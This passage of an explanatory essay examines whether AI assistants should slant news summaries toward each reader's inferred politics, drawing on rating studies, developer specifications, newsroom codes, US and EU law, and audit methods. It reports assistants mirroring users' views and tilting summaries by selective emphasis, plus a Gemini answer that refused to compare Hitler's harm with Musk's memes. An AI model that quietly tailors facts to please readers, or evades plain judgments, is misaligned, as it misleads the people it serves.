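The experiment doesn't establish that the coverage was fair, and one side's complaints may have been partly justified. The effect also doesn't always appear. In a phone survey of 160 voters just before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers found that 66% thought the media had been fair. Of those who did see bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few of these people still felt strongly about the campaign. A summary about Calder would probably draw more complaints in Calder than elsewhere.

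### Why tailored summaries can seem fair to everyone

If people judge fairness by what they already believe, a system can earn better ratings by becoming less balanced. Suppose 0 is balanced on a scale of slant, supporters of the Calder deployment think an accurate account would be at +2, and opponents think it would be at −2. Both groups would see a balanced summary as slanted two points against them. Giving each group a version that matches its beliefs would stop the complaints, but the two summaries would be four points apart.

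Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 divisive policies, such as gun control and school vouchers, and had them rate one AI answer on each. GPT-5.4 wrote some answers from one side's perspective and others with a short paragraph for each side. Participants didn't know which model had written an answer or how the researchers had prompted it. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the participant's side of the issue.

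| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

An assistant that gave everyone the balanced answer would score 0.68 from one side and 0.69 from the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 if it gave each side its own version. To a developer who looked only at how each group rated the answers it received, tailoring would seem more popular and just as even-handed. The developer would see the problem only by having each side rate the other's version, because approval then falls below 0.5.

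Asking people directly whether an answer is fair hardly helps distinguish balanced answers from tailored ones. Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower, on average, for balanced answers than for tailored answers, which took the participant's side. So tailored answers would not seem much fairer than balanced ones, as the simple example above predicts.

The results are also encouraging for balance, which lowered approval by less than 10% on average. The drop was much larger on a few issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side's case. One participant wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers. These results concern answers to policy questions, though,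 and people may be more willing to hear both sides in a report of events.

### What Americans see in AI answers

In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall described earlier, both Republicans and Democrats mostly said that AI models lean left. If the hostile media effect were the only influence on ratings, Democrats would have said that the models lean right.

Participants made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each. They compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Grimmer, quoted in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, said the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and the direction of any bias.

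The models came from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left lean in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought the lean was stronger. Participants saw a lean four times as large in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. They rated xAI's models the second most slanted, after OpenAI's, despite xAI's promises of unbiased answers.

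The agreement between the parties is fairly strong evidence that the answers leaned left, because Democrats had no partisan reason to say so. The gap in how much lean each party saw is harder to interpret. Republicans may have exaggerated the lean because of the hostile media effect, or Democrats may have overlooked some of it because they shared it.

Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean most among Republicans. One Google model's neutral answer about the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides. But the neutral answers also used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from their content and how much from their careful tone. A summary of Calder could describe the situation as complex and still leave out the burned police cars.

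In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a newer round of ratings, covering major models released by late summer 2025. Participants rated Grok as the furthest left, and Gemini was the only model they didn't see as noticeably left-leaning. Even Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models. Stray and colleagues later tested Grok 4.1 and found nearly equal approval from the liberal (0.61) and conservative (0.60) sides, while the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick all did better with liberals. Grok may have changed, but approval and perceived slant are different measures. Both of Grok's scores were low, and newer models have since replaced most of these models.

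The length of an answer can also affect its slant. For the *Washington Post*, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked newer models political questions, without relying on reader ratings. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. But the test limited answers to 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun without this limit, in which 62% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only the left's case. Removing the rest of the test's standing instructions as well lowered the share to 34%, and excluding questions that didn't really divide the parties lowered it to 16%. Very short news summaries may have the same problem.

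### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

Hall's research found a preference for neutral answers, which seems to conflict with the data from Stray and colleagues, where each side most approved of answers that took its own side. Much of this conflict is probably because the researchers classified the answers differently.

Hall and his coauthors relied on participants' perceptions of slant, and people may be more likely to call an answer unslanted if they like it. Stray and colleagues told the model to take a side, so their classification doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the result. Stray's study is therefore better evidence about how people react to slant, whether or not they notice it, while Hall's shows that people dislike the slant they notice. Both findings could well be true, and together they are a reason for caution about tailored summaries, because readers are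 probably least likely to notice slant toward their own side.

Hall suggests in Free Systems that users may want neutral answers when they think about it but still prefer, in the moment, a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. He says, without giving figures, that research has found that people prefer personalized chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed.

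The experiments described earlier give this only mixed support. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less. In the UK experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people learned about as much from a chatbot that supported their beliefs as from an ordinary one. An assistant that keeps agreeing with someone for months might have different effects.

### Telling readers that AI changed the story

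Disclosure is a common proposal for making tailored news acceptable. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a University of Delaware study, examined a simple form of it. The researchers had AI models rewrite an article about local emergency managers who no longer counted on federal help after disasters. The four rewrites combined a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing. Each had 45 readers, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and another 45 people read the original.

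Readers first rated their version from 1 to 7 without knowing that AI had changed it. The researchers then told them about the change, showed them the original article and asked for new ratings on the same scale.

| Version | Bias before | Bias after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.27 | 5.49 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.42 | 5.44 | 5.09 |
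| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 4.96 | 5.20 | 4.87 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 4.91 | 5.42 | 4.87 |

The paper's detailed results show that trust fell by about 0.26 points after disclosure across the four versions (p = 0.042), although its abstract describes a modest improvement. Disclosure had no clear effect on perceived bias.

Even the decline in trust is weak evidence about labels. Readers learned about the AI's role and saw the original at the same stage, so they may have trusted the article less because they could see what the AI had changed. No group rated the article again without the disclosure, and another analysis by the researchers found no reliable effect. Readers of a tailored summary would also usually see the label before they start reading, with no other version to compare.

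The most relevant result for tailored news is that readers of a one-sided version did not report clearly more bias, or clearly more lopsided arguments, than readers of a balanced one. Extreme language seemed to raise perceived bias a little, especially in the balanced version, but no difference between individual versions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. If readers do respond more to tone than to missing arguments, a calm summary that leaves out one side's facts could easily get good ratings.

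The study was too small to rule out modest effects, and it used only one article. Oddly, readers rated the original news article high on both bias (5.0) and trustworthiness (5.4), which suggests that some may have chosen high numbers for everything. The researchers also discarded 115 of 225 sets of written comments, some of which were plainly AI-generated or off-topic.

### Relevant topics and agreeable angles

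Surveys find a moderate appetite for personalized news, but most ask about the choice of stories or the format rather than framing. The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) asked people in 27 countries and territories how comfortable they were with websites and apps that automatically select content for them. Close to half were comfortable with this for news, fewer than for weather, music or online television but more than for social media.

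People who were comfortable with personalized news selection mostly said it saved time or found relevant stories, such as news about their own city or province. Some trusted software to be less biased than human editors, and others thought it gave them more varied viewpoints. Those who were uncomfortable worried about privacy, missing important stories, and bias or manipulation. One 61-year-old American woman complained that "the algorithm is always wrong about me." Some people in both groups were therefore concerned about slant, but they disagreed about whether personalization would reduce or increase it.

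When the Reuters Institute also asked about specific uses of AI, summaries and translations attracted the most interest, followed by customized homepages and alerts, but none appealed to as many as 30% of people. The institute's 2026 survey found a higher share for summaries, but it put that question only to people who already used chatbots for news, so the result doesn't show that interest grew. Pew's figures on how often Americans get news from chatbots measure use, and people can find a chatbot handy without wanting it to take their side.

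Khatiwada and colleagues asked about something closer to framing. They described an opt-in AI summary that softened distressing language about subjects such as war or discrimination without changing the facts. Of their 225 participants, 29% would be comfortable relying on it, another 34% would be if it were clearly labeled, 25% would want human oversight, and only 9% rejected it completely.

That is much more enthusiasm than the Reuters Institute found, but the samples are hardly comparable, and the question included several reassurances. The answers are not good evidence of support for silently adapting news to a reader's inferred politics, which the reader has not turned on and may change the selection of facts. A fairer question would ask people whether they want an assistant to guess how they vote and stress different facts based on that guess. It could also ask whether they want it to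 do this for people who vote the other way. The best evidence so far of demand for slant comes from people's choices in the TailorMadeTimes app, where partisans spent about a quarter of their reading time on their own side's version.

### When fairness ratings can be trusted

Fairness ratings are most useful when people on opposing sides rate the same text. Stray and colleagues build this into their definition of neutrality. They first keep only the answers that are on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. From these, they choose the answer that the two sides like most equally:

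$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here $P$ is the set of answers on the frontier, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores for an answer $y$. The first step matters because an answer that everyone hates equally would otherwise count as neutral. On 60% of the issues, the balanced answer was the best of those tested, and no other type of answer was best on more than 15%.

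When everyone reads the same summary, each side's suspicion of the other helps expose omissions. Supporters of the Calder deployment will object if the summary leaves out the burned cars, and opponents will object if it leaves out the fall in violent crime. Tailoring removes this check because each side no longer sees the version written for the other.

Even ratings of a shared text have limits, because people can object only to omissions they know about. They also don't judge fairness separately from other qualities. Participants' answers about whether a response was fair, included their view, summarized the issue well and deserved approval were all positively correlated. Someone who calls a summary fair may mostly mean that they like it, so the rating is a poor guide to whether the summary is complete.

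Ratings are least reliable when the facts favor one side. If many supporters of the deployment wrongly believed that crime had risen, they might see a true sentence saying it had fallen as biased, and a model trying to please both sides could learn to leave it out. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values to limit this problem. They expect that requiring approval from both sides will discourage misleading arguments, but they leave the question to future research. Hall gives an extreme example of a model being too reluctant to take a position. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that each person should decide.

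## What developers, newsrooms and the law require

Somebody has to decide what an assistant should do when the fairest summary isn't the one readers rate highest. AI developers have written rules on political balance for their models, news organizations have older rules for their journalists, and governments have begun to add their own. Nearly all of these rules concern bias in a single answer, so applying them to an assistant that varies its emphasis by reader takes some interpretation.

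### OpenAI's rules on balance and personalization

The most detailed rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. From strongest to weakest, these are root, system, developer, user and guideline. An instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level.

The two weakest levels matter most for tailored news. A user can change a user-level default only by explicitly asking. The context of a request or the user's history can also override a guideline. For example, asking for a realistic pirate voice overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the user doesn't mention it. OpenAI adds that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalization should never override anything above the guideline level.

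Whether memory may change a summary's political framing therefore depends on the level of the objectivity rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" as user-level rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which cover later updates up to August 18, 2026, mention no change to either rule's level.

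If both rules are still at that level, the policy for Calder is fairly clear. A reader who asks how a supporter of the deployment would tell the story should get that version. If the system has only inferred support from past conversations, it should give the objective version, because the reader hasn't asked for the supporter's. A reader who asks why the president is "occupying" Calder should also get the objective version, because a loaded word is only a hint.

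But the rule applies to each answer separately. A short, objective summary of Calder might have room to mention only one of the injured officers and the cost of the deployment. An assistant could tell supporters about the officers and opponents about the cost, and each summary might look objective on its own. Preventing this would require a rule about how answers to different people may differ.

The policy is also looser outside OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to respect the limit on personalization but doesn't require it, and a developer's instructions override the user-level default of objectivity. A partisan news app could therefore probably slant its summaries deliberately, though not without limit, because OpenAI prohibits manipulation and the erosion of civic participation in every deployment.

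OpenAI also admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Princeton's audit may have found an example, as memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly toward users' parties. But the company seems to regard mirroring as a fault, because its bias tests check whether ChatGPT amplifies a user's emotional political language, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*.

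### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on all sides. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Claude should be willing to make one side's case when a user asks for it, in terms that people on that side would recognize. Companies that build on Claude can change some of these defaults.

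The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution apply more directly to tailored summaries than its rules on balance do. They count it as deception if Claude intentionally creates a false impression, even by framing true statements selectively. The constitution also suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them. An assistant that had quietly left the burned police cars out of an opponent's summary would have trouble passing that test. But the constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasize out of compassion, and it has no specific rule that a summary must be the same for readers with different politics.

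Google, xAI and Microsoft have published less on the subject. Google has said it designed its Gemini app to offer multiple perspectives on subjective topics. In instructions made public in 2025, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question concerned current events. It also let Grok ignore a user's restrictions if a political question forced a partisan answer, so it was less willing than OpenAI or Anthropic to supply a slant on request. Microsoft's long-standing principles for responsible AI include fairness and transparency, but they are too general to determine how Copilot should summarize Calder for two different voters.

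### Impartiality in newsrooms

News organizations wrote their codes for a single version of each story. The BBC's editorial guidelines require "due impartiality", meaning impartiality adequate and appropriate to the subject, the audience's likely expectations and how clearly the BBC has labelled the content. The Reuters Trust Principles, which date from 1941, commit the agency to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. A news agency also has a commercial reason to give everyone the same account, because it sells its reports to papers on both the left and the right.

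Neither code forbids tailored versions, but an editor who applied either to an AI summary would presumably require each version to be impartial on its own, so both tilted Calder summaries would fail. In this respect the newsroom standard is stricter than invariance.

The BBC's reference to what audiences expect leaves some room for labelled perspectives, such as an opinion column, but much less for an unlabelled slant based on a reader's inferred political views.

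Newsrooms that have personalized stories with AI have mostly avoided tailoring the framing to readers' politics. In December 2025, the *Washington Post* introduced a podcast that AI generates for each listener, who chooses the topics, length and hosts but not a political angle. Semafor reported that the paper's staff found invented or misattributed quotations, and cases where the podcast presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position. AI can therefore distort a newsroom's framing even when the newsroom isn't trying to match that framing to the reader.

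### What the US government will buy

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance directing agencies to put both principles into contracts and get model documentation from vendors.

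The exception clearly protects a perspective the user asked for. It probably would not protect a vendor that deliberately built a system to guess federal employees' politics and adapt their news to match, since an employee who asked a plain question would not have prompted the slant. But the word "intentionally" matters, since a vendor may not have intended any partisan judgment if its model mirrors users because of how people rated its answers in training.

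The order also has its own political direction. In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, a civil liberties group) point out that the order names ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. They accept that the order may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose which speech it adopts through its purchases. They object to extending the same approach to products that everyone else uses.

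### The FTC's case against hidden steering

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed treating some political bias in AI as deception. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC's announcement (2026), a December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commission approved the proposal 2–0.

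To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truth and accuracy because companies market them as tools that distill human knowledge and solve problems. It concludes that a company is likely to deceive consumers if it steers its system toward some other objective without telling them. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the company's motive makes no difference, whether it is to make money, shape public opinion or comply with a state law.

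The proposal has several limits. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC is generally less concerned about hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technological limitations. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes a passage in which the FTC also accepts that a user might ask for something else ahead of accuracy, such as entertainment. By the same reasoning, a summary written from a perspective the reader has requested should be safe.

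A company can also pursue an unexpected objective if it discloses that objective clearly enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service isn't sufficient. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the more a disclosure conflicts with consumers' expectations, the more prominent and persistent it must be. For news, this would probably mean a notice on or near the summary.

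The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the statement. Public comments closed on July 31, and the official record still described it as proposed at the end of August. Even a final version would only be guidance on how the agency reads an existing law, and a court could disagree.

### Objections to the FTC proposal

Civil liberties groups and think tanks mostly object that the government would be judging political speech. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that the FTC's authority covers commercial speech, such as advertising, whereas an AI's answers to questions are usually non-commercial. The think tank accepts that the FTC could act against an assistant that recommended products because of a hidden financial interest, but a summary of Calder doesn't sell anything.

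The best precedent Szóka and colleagues cite is a 2004 petition for the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Although the slogan was an advertising claim, the FTC's chairman declined because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself. Szóka and colleagues think the same problem applies to an AI company's claim to be accurate or objective. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, in which the Supreme Court wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide on the right balance of private expression.

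Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also object on technical grounds that no unaltered model exists for a company to distort. A model trained only on raw text is unsuitable for many useful tasks, and the human ratings developers use to improve it reflect people's values. An individual factual claim can be accurate or inaccurate, but the three groups think it makes no sense to call a model's overall behavior accurate, just as it makes no sense to call a search engine's ranking accurate.

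This objection is fairly persuasive about emphasis, because the facts alone don't determine which five belong in a short summary of Calder. But it is less persuasive about the practice the FTC describes, because a company can deliberately mislead people even if no perfectly neutral alternative exists.

Critics also believe the FTC has already taken a side. Its examples include a developer who trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" and a company that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, a media advocacy group, call this viewpoint discrimination and say the key terms are too vague for anyone to know what the policy forbids. They see no evidence that telling customers about slavery, for example, would lead them to pay for something that doesn't work as advertised. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins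 Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The joint comments warn that a future commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the proposal is narrower than its rhetoric suggests, because its legal analysis covers the claims companies make about their models, not the statements the models produce. A company could make its chatbot as progressive as it liked, provided it never claimed or implied otherwise. But the FTC thinks nearly every AI company has implied otherwise by selling a tool for solving problems. Moriarty notes that the commission once rejected a similar theory, that merely offering a product implied it was safe, because the theory would have had almost no limits.

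The International Center for Law & Economics examined the major providers' own statements to see what they had promised, and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

### Would the FTC's theory cover silent tailoring?

According to Inside Privacy, the FTC's examples are changes that advance ideological goals, respond to political or public pressure, or avoid liability under state laws. They do not include adapting news to each reader's inferred politics, so any claim that the proposal covers this is an inference.

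The inference is reasonable because the FTC objects to steering a system toward "unexpected objectives", and someone who asks what happened in Calder probably doesn't expect the assistant to aim for the version they will like. Moriarty also thinks the theory extends to other things users might reasonably expect, including that an AI will use personal information only for the purposes they provided it for. A user who mentioned being a Republican while asking how to register for a primary did not provide that information to shape the news they get.

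But the FTC is mainly worried about companies that impose an ideology, and an assistant that agrees with everybody doesn't do that. In a footnote that Szóka and colleagues quote, the commission admits that the line may be hard to draw but says that "a singular ideological objective" crosses it. Tailoring may also be unintentional, and a company could argue that mirroring is a flaw left over from training, more like a hallucination than a design decision. That argument would weaken if the company measured the effect and chose to leave it in place.

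The FTC might find tailoring easier to police than bias, because it would not have to decide which account of Calder is right. If a company promised that a user's politics never affect its summaries, an investigator could test that with a persona audit, which makes the promise much easier to check than the slogan "Fair and Balanced". But somebody would still have to judge which differences between summaries were political, and the precedents that Szóka and colleagues accept for checking claims about media content all involve health.

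### European limits on guessing someone's politics

US proposals focus on what an AI system outputs, but European data protection law restricts inferring a reader's political views. The GDPR prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent.

The EU's special protection for sensitive data extends to inferences. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that the special protection applied because a partner's name, though not sensitive by itself, can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Political opinions are on the same list as sexual orientation, so the reasoning should also apply to a reader's inferred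 party.

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. An assistant that mistook a progressive gun owner for a conservative could therefore still break the rule.

Another case from 2023 involved something very close to an inferred political view. A man sued Austria's postal service because its algorithm, which estimated people's affinity for political parties from social and demographic data, had linked him to a party he found offensive. The Court of Justice ruled only on compensation (C-300/21). It held that a breach of the GDPR does not automatically entitle someone to damages, but that harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated.

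Under these rulings, an assistant that stored "user is conservative" and used it to choose facts about Calder would very probably need the user's explicit consent. Accepting general terms of service would not be enough, but turning on a clearly described political setting might be. This fits the distinction between inferred views and requested perspectives fairly closely.

The law is much less clear when a language model reads a user's past complaints about taxes and shifts its emphasis without recording any conclusion about the user's party. If any text that might reveal political opinions gets special protection, a large share of ordinary chat histories does too, and a company would need explicit consent to use memory at all. A court might be reluctant to accept that result. The GDPR also hardly applies to a default summary that is slanted the same way for everybody, because writing one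 requires no data about the reader.

### Recommendations without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The requirement covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and takes effect only after the European Commission has designated the service as very large.

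The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in April 2023. In 2024 it asked both companies about the risks of their generative AI features, so it evidently thinks the law covers AI answers inside a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. The Commission said in late 2025 that it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. A designation for search might not cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Smaller assistants and most news apps are below the threshold.

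It is also unclear whether a summary counts as a recommendation. The law defines a recommender system as one that suggests information to users or decides its order and prominence. An assistant fits this description fairly well when it chooses which articles to read and cite, but only loosely when it chooses which facts to put first in a paragraph, since lawmakers had feeds and search results in mind.

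Even where the duty applies, a service may leave profiling on by default, subject to the GDPR's rules on consent. Users then have to find the alternative and switch to it. Most people who had sliders in the TailorMadeTimes app tried them at first and then left them alone, so such an option would probably protect mainly readers who already worry about personalization.

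## How to test whether summaries are neutral across audiences

Anyone enforcing a rule about neutral summaries has to measure both invariance, which is whether the summaries stay the same for different readers, and slant, which is how far they lean to one side for all readers. A company that calls its assistant neutral could mean either, and an assistant can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose judges score summaries from −3 (most favorable to the left) to +3 (most favorable to the right). An assistant that gives every reader a Calder summary scoring +1.5 is invariant across readers but slanted to the right. Another assistant might give opponents of the deployment a summary scoring −1.5, supporters one scoring +1.5, and readers it knows nothing about a default summary scoring 0. An auditor who tested only the default would report that the assistant is balanced and miss the three-point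 gap between the summaries that opponents and supporters receive.

Most published audits measure a model's overall political position. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers compared the positions in these texts with those of the parties in parliament. Most of the models usually ended up near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. An assistant that mirrored its users' views could get the same result, because this method doesn't compare texts written for different people.

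Measuring a summary's level of political slant also requires a midpoint, and the political center differs between Sweden and the United States. Invariance is easier to test because the auditor only has to compare the summaries that the same assistant gives different readers. But an assistant that refused every political question would pass, so the test should also record refusals and how much information each summary gives.

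### Setting up the test

The auditor starts with a set of stories and, in the first round, gives the assistant the same source articles on each story for every reader. If the assistant searches the web, two summaries may differ because it found different articles, so search should be off at first and can be turned on in a second round. Some stories should contain facts that are awkward for the left, and others facts that are awkward for the right. Otherwise the test could miss an assistant that adapts its framing only when the news is bad for the reader's side.

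For each story, the auditor also lists the established facts before anyone reads a summary, as with the twelve for Calder. An auditor who makes the list afterwards is likely to forget the facts that the summaries left out.

The tester then keeps the request the same, word for word, and changes the information about the reader. The strongest cue is a party stated in the same message. Weaker, more realistic cues include a line in the custom instructions, a saved memory, and a history of several dozen conversations about recipes and cover letters in which politics comes up once. Testers can use the strong cues to find out what a model is capable of and the realistic ones to find out what readers are likely to get.

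Each pair of reader histories should be identical except for the politics. The histories have to be invented, because real readers with different politics also differ in other ways. For example, if both invented readers grow soybeans in Iowa, but one complains about Republicans and the other about Democrats, a difference in their tariff summaries can't be due to their occupation or location.

Two control groups make the results easier to interpret. In one, the assistant gets an equally long history with no political content, because having any history may change how it writes. In the other, the prompt explicitly asks for a supporter's or an opponent's perspective. Those summaries should differ, so if the judges can't tell them apart, their failure to find differences elsewhere is only weak evidence of neutrality.

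Auditors have to send each request several times under each condition, as the Center for Information Technology Policy did in its audit. The requests should also go out close together, because a developer may update the model partway through the test. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, waited until every session was ready, then submitted the same question to all of them within seconds. They also started a new chat for each question and turned memory off. If an auditor needs memory on, the test questions can themselves enter the memory. The safest solution is to use several identical accounts or to restore the same memory before each run.

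Before scoring, someone should remove the summaries' formatting and any phrase that reveals who the reader is, such as "for a farmer like you", and shuffle the summaries. The auditor should keep a record of the deleted phrases, since they show that the assistant used information about the reader.

### Measuring a change in slant

Two numbers summarize the scores. The excess difference, $E$, is the average gap between cued and uncued answers minus the average gap between two uncued answers. The directional shift, $D$, is the mean slant under a right-wing cue minus the mean slant under a left-wing cue:

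$$E = \text{mean}\,|s_{\text{cued}} - s_{\text{uncued}}| - \text{mean}\,|s_{\text{uncued}} - s'_{\text{uncued}}|$$

$$D = \text{mean}(s_{\text{right}}) - \text{mean}(s_{\text{left}})$$

Here $s$ is an answer's slant score, and $s'$ is the score of a second answer to the same uncued request. The table gives invented scores for two assistants that each summarized one story six times.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
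|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Left-wing cue | −1, −0.5 | −1, 1.5 |
| Right-wing cue | 1, 1.5 | −0.5, 1 |
| Average gap, cued and uncued | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap between the two uncued answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excess difference, $E$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Directional shift, $D$ | 2.0 | 0 |

The average gap is the mean of eight comparisons, each between one of the four cued answers and one of the two uncued ones. Assistant A's answers average 1.25 under the right-wing cue and −0.75 under the left-wing cue, so its $D$ is 2.0. Assistant B's answers average 0.25 under either cue, so its $D$ is 0.

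Both assistants change their answers by the same amount when they have a cue, but only Assistant A's answers shift toward the reader's politics. Assistant B's answers become more erratic, which may be a fault but isn't mirroring. A negative $D$ would mean that the assistant's answers shift away from its readers' politics.

The excess difference, $E$, is also poor at detecting a small, steady shift. If repeated answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, moving every cued answer by a tenth of a point widens the average gap by only about 0.006. If each side's answers moved a tenth of a point toward that side, the directional shift, $D$, would be 0.2. $D$ is therefore the better measure of whether assistants tailor news to readers' politics, and $E$ is a useful check for changes in other directions.

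### Showing that a difference is small

An audit may find no statistically significant shift either because the summaries are the same for everyone or because the audit was too small to detect a difference. If developers can claim neutrality whenever an audit finds no significant shift, they have an incentive to test as little as possible.

Equivalence testing reverses the incentive to collect too little data, because a small sample makes the assistant less likely to pass. Before collecting data, the auditor sets a margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. The auditor then calculates a confidence interval, the range of true shifts reasonably compatible with the data. The assistant passes only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Auditors usually use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end.

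In the next table, the margin is 0.2 points in either direction, and the shift varies between stories with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Stories | Measured $D$ | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.49 | No | No |
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes | Yes |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 | Yes | No |

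A careless developer might want to publish the audit in the first row because it found no significant difference, but the true shift could be almost half a point. In the third row, the assistant does respond to readers' politics, but by less than the amount the auditor had decided to tolerate.

With these figures, the test would need about 215 stories to give an assistant that didn't shift at all an 80% chance of passing. Asking about one story 215 times would not be enough, because the assistant might be even-handed about Calder but not about tariffs. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues treat each question as one unit of evidence when they estimate how consistent answers are.

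The allowed margin between summaries' scores depends on how much tailoring people are willing to accept, so no formula can set it. One standard might be the usual gap in scores between summaries of two respected news agencies' reports on the same event. Allowing any difference too small for a reader to notice would be a bad standard, because readers can't notice a missing fact. The auditor has to publish the margin before testing, because a developer that picks it after seeing the results can always find one that its product passes.

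A small average can hide a few large shifts, so an auditor needs a second limit, such as a cap on the share of stories that shift by more than, say, one point.

### Counting the facts

Slant scores have a weakness that no amount of data can fix, which is that a judge who reads only the summary mostly reacts to its language. Here are two more summaries of Calder:

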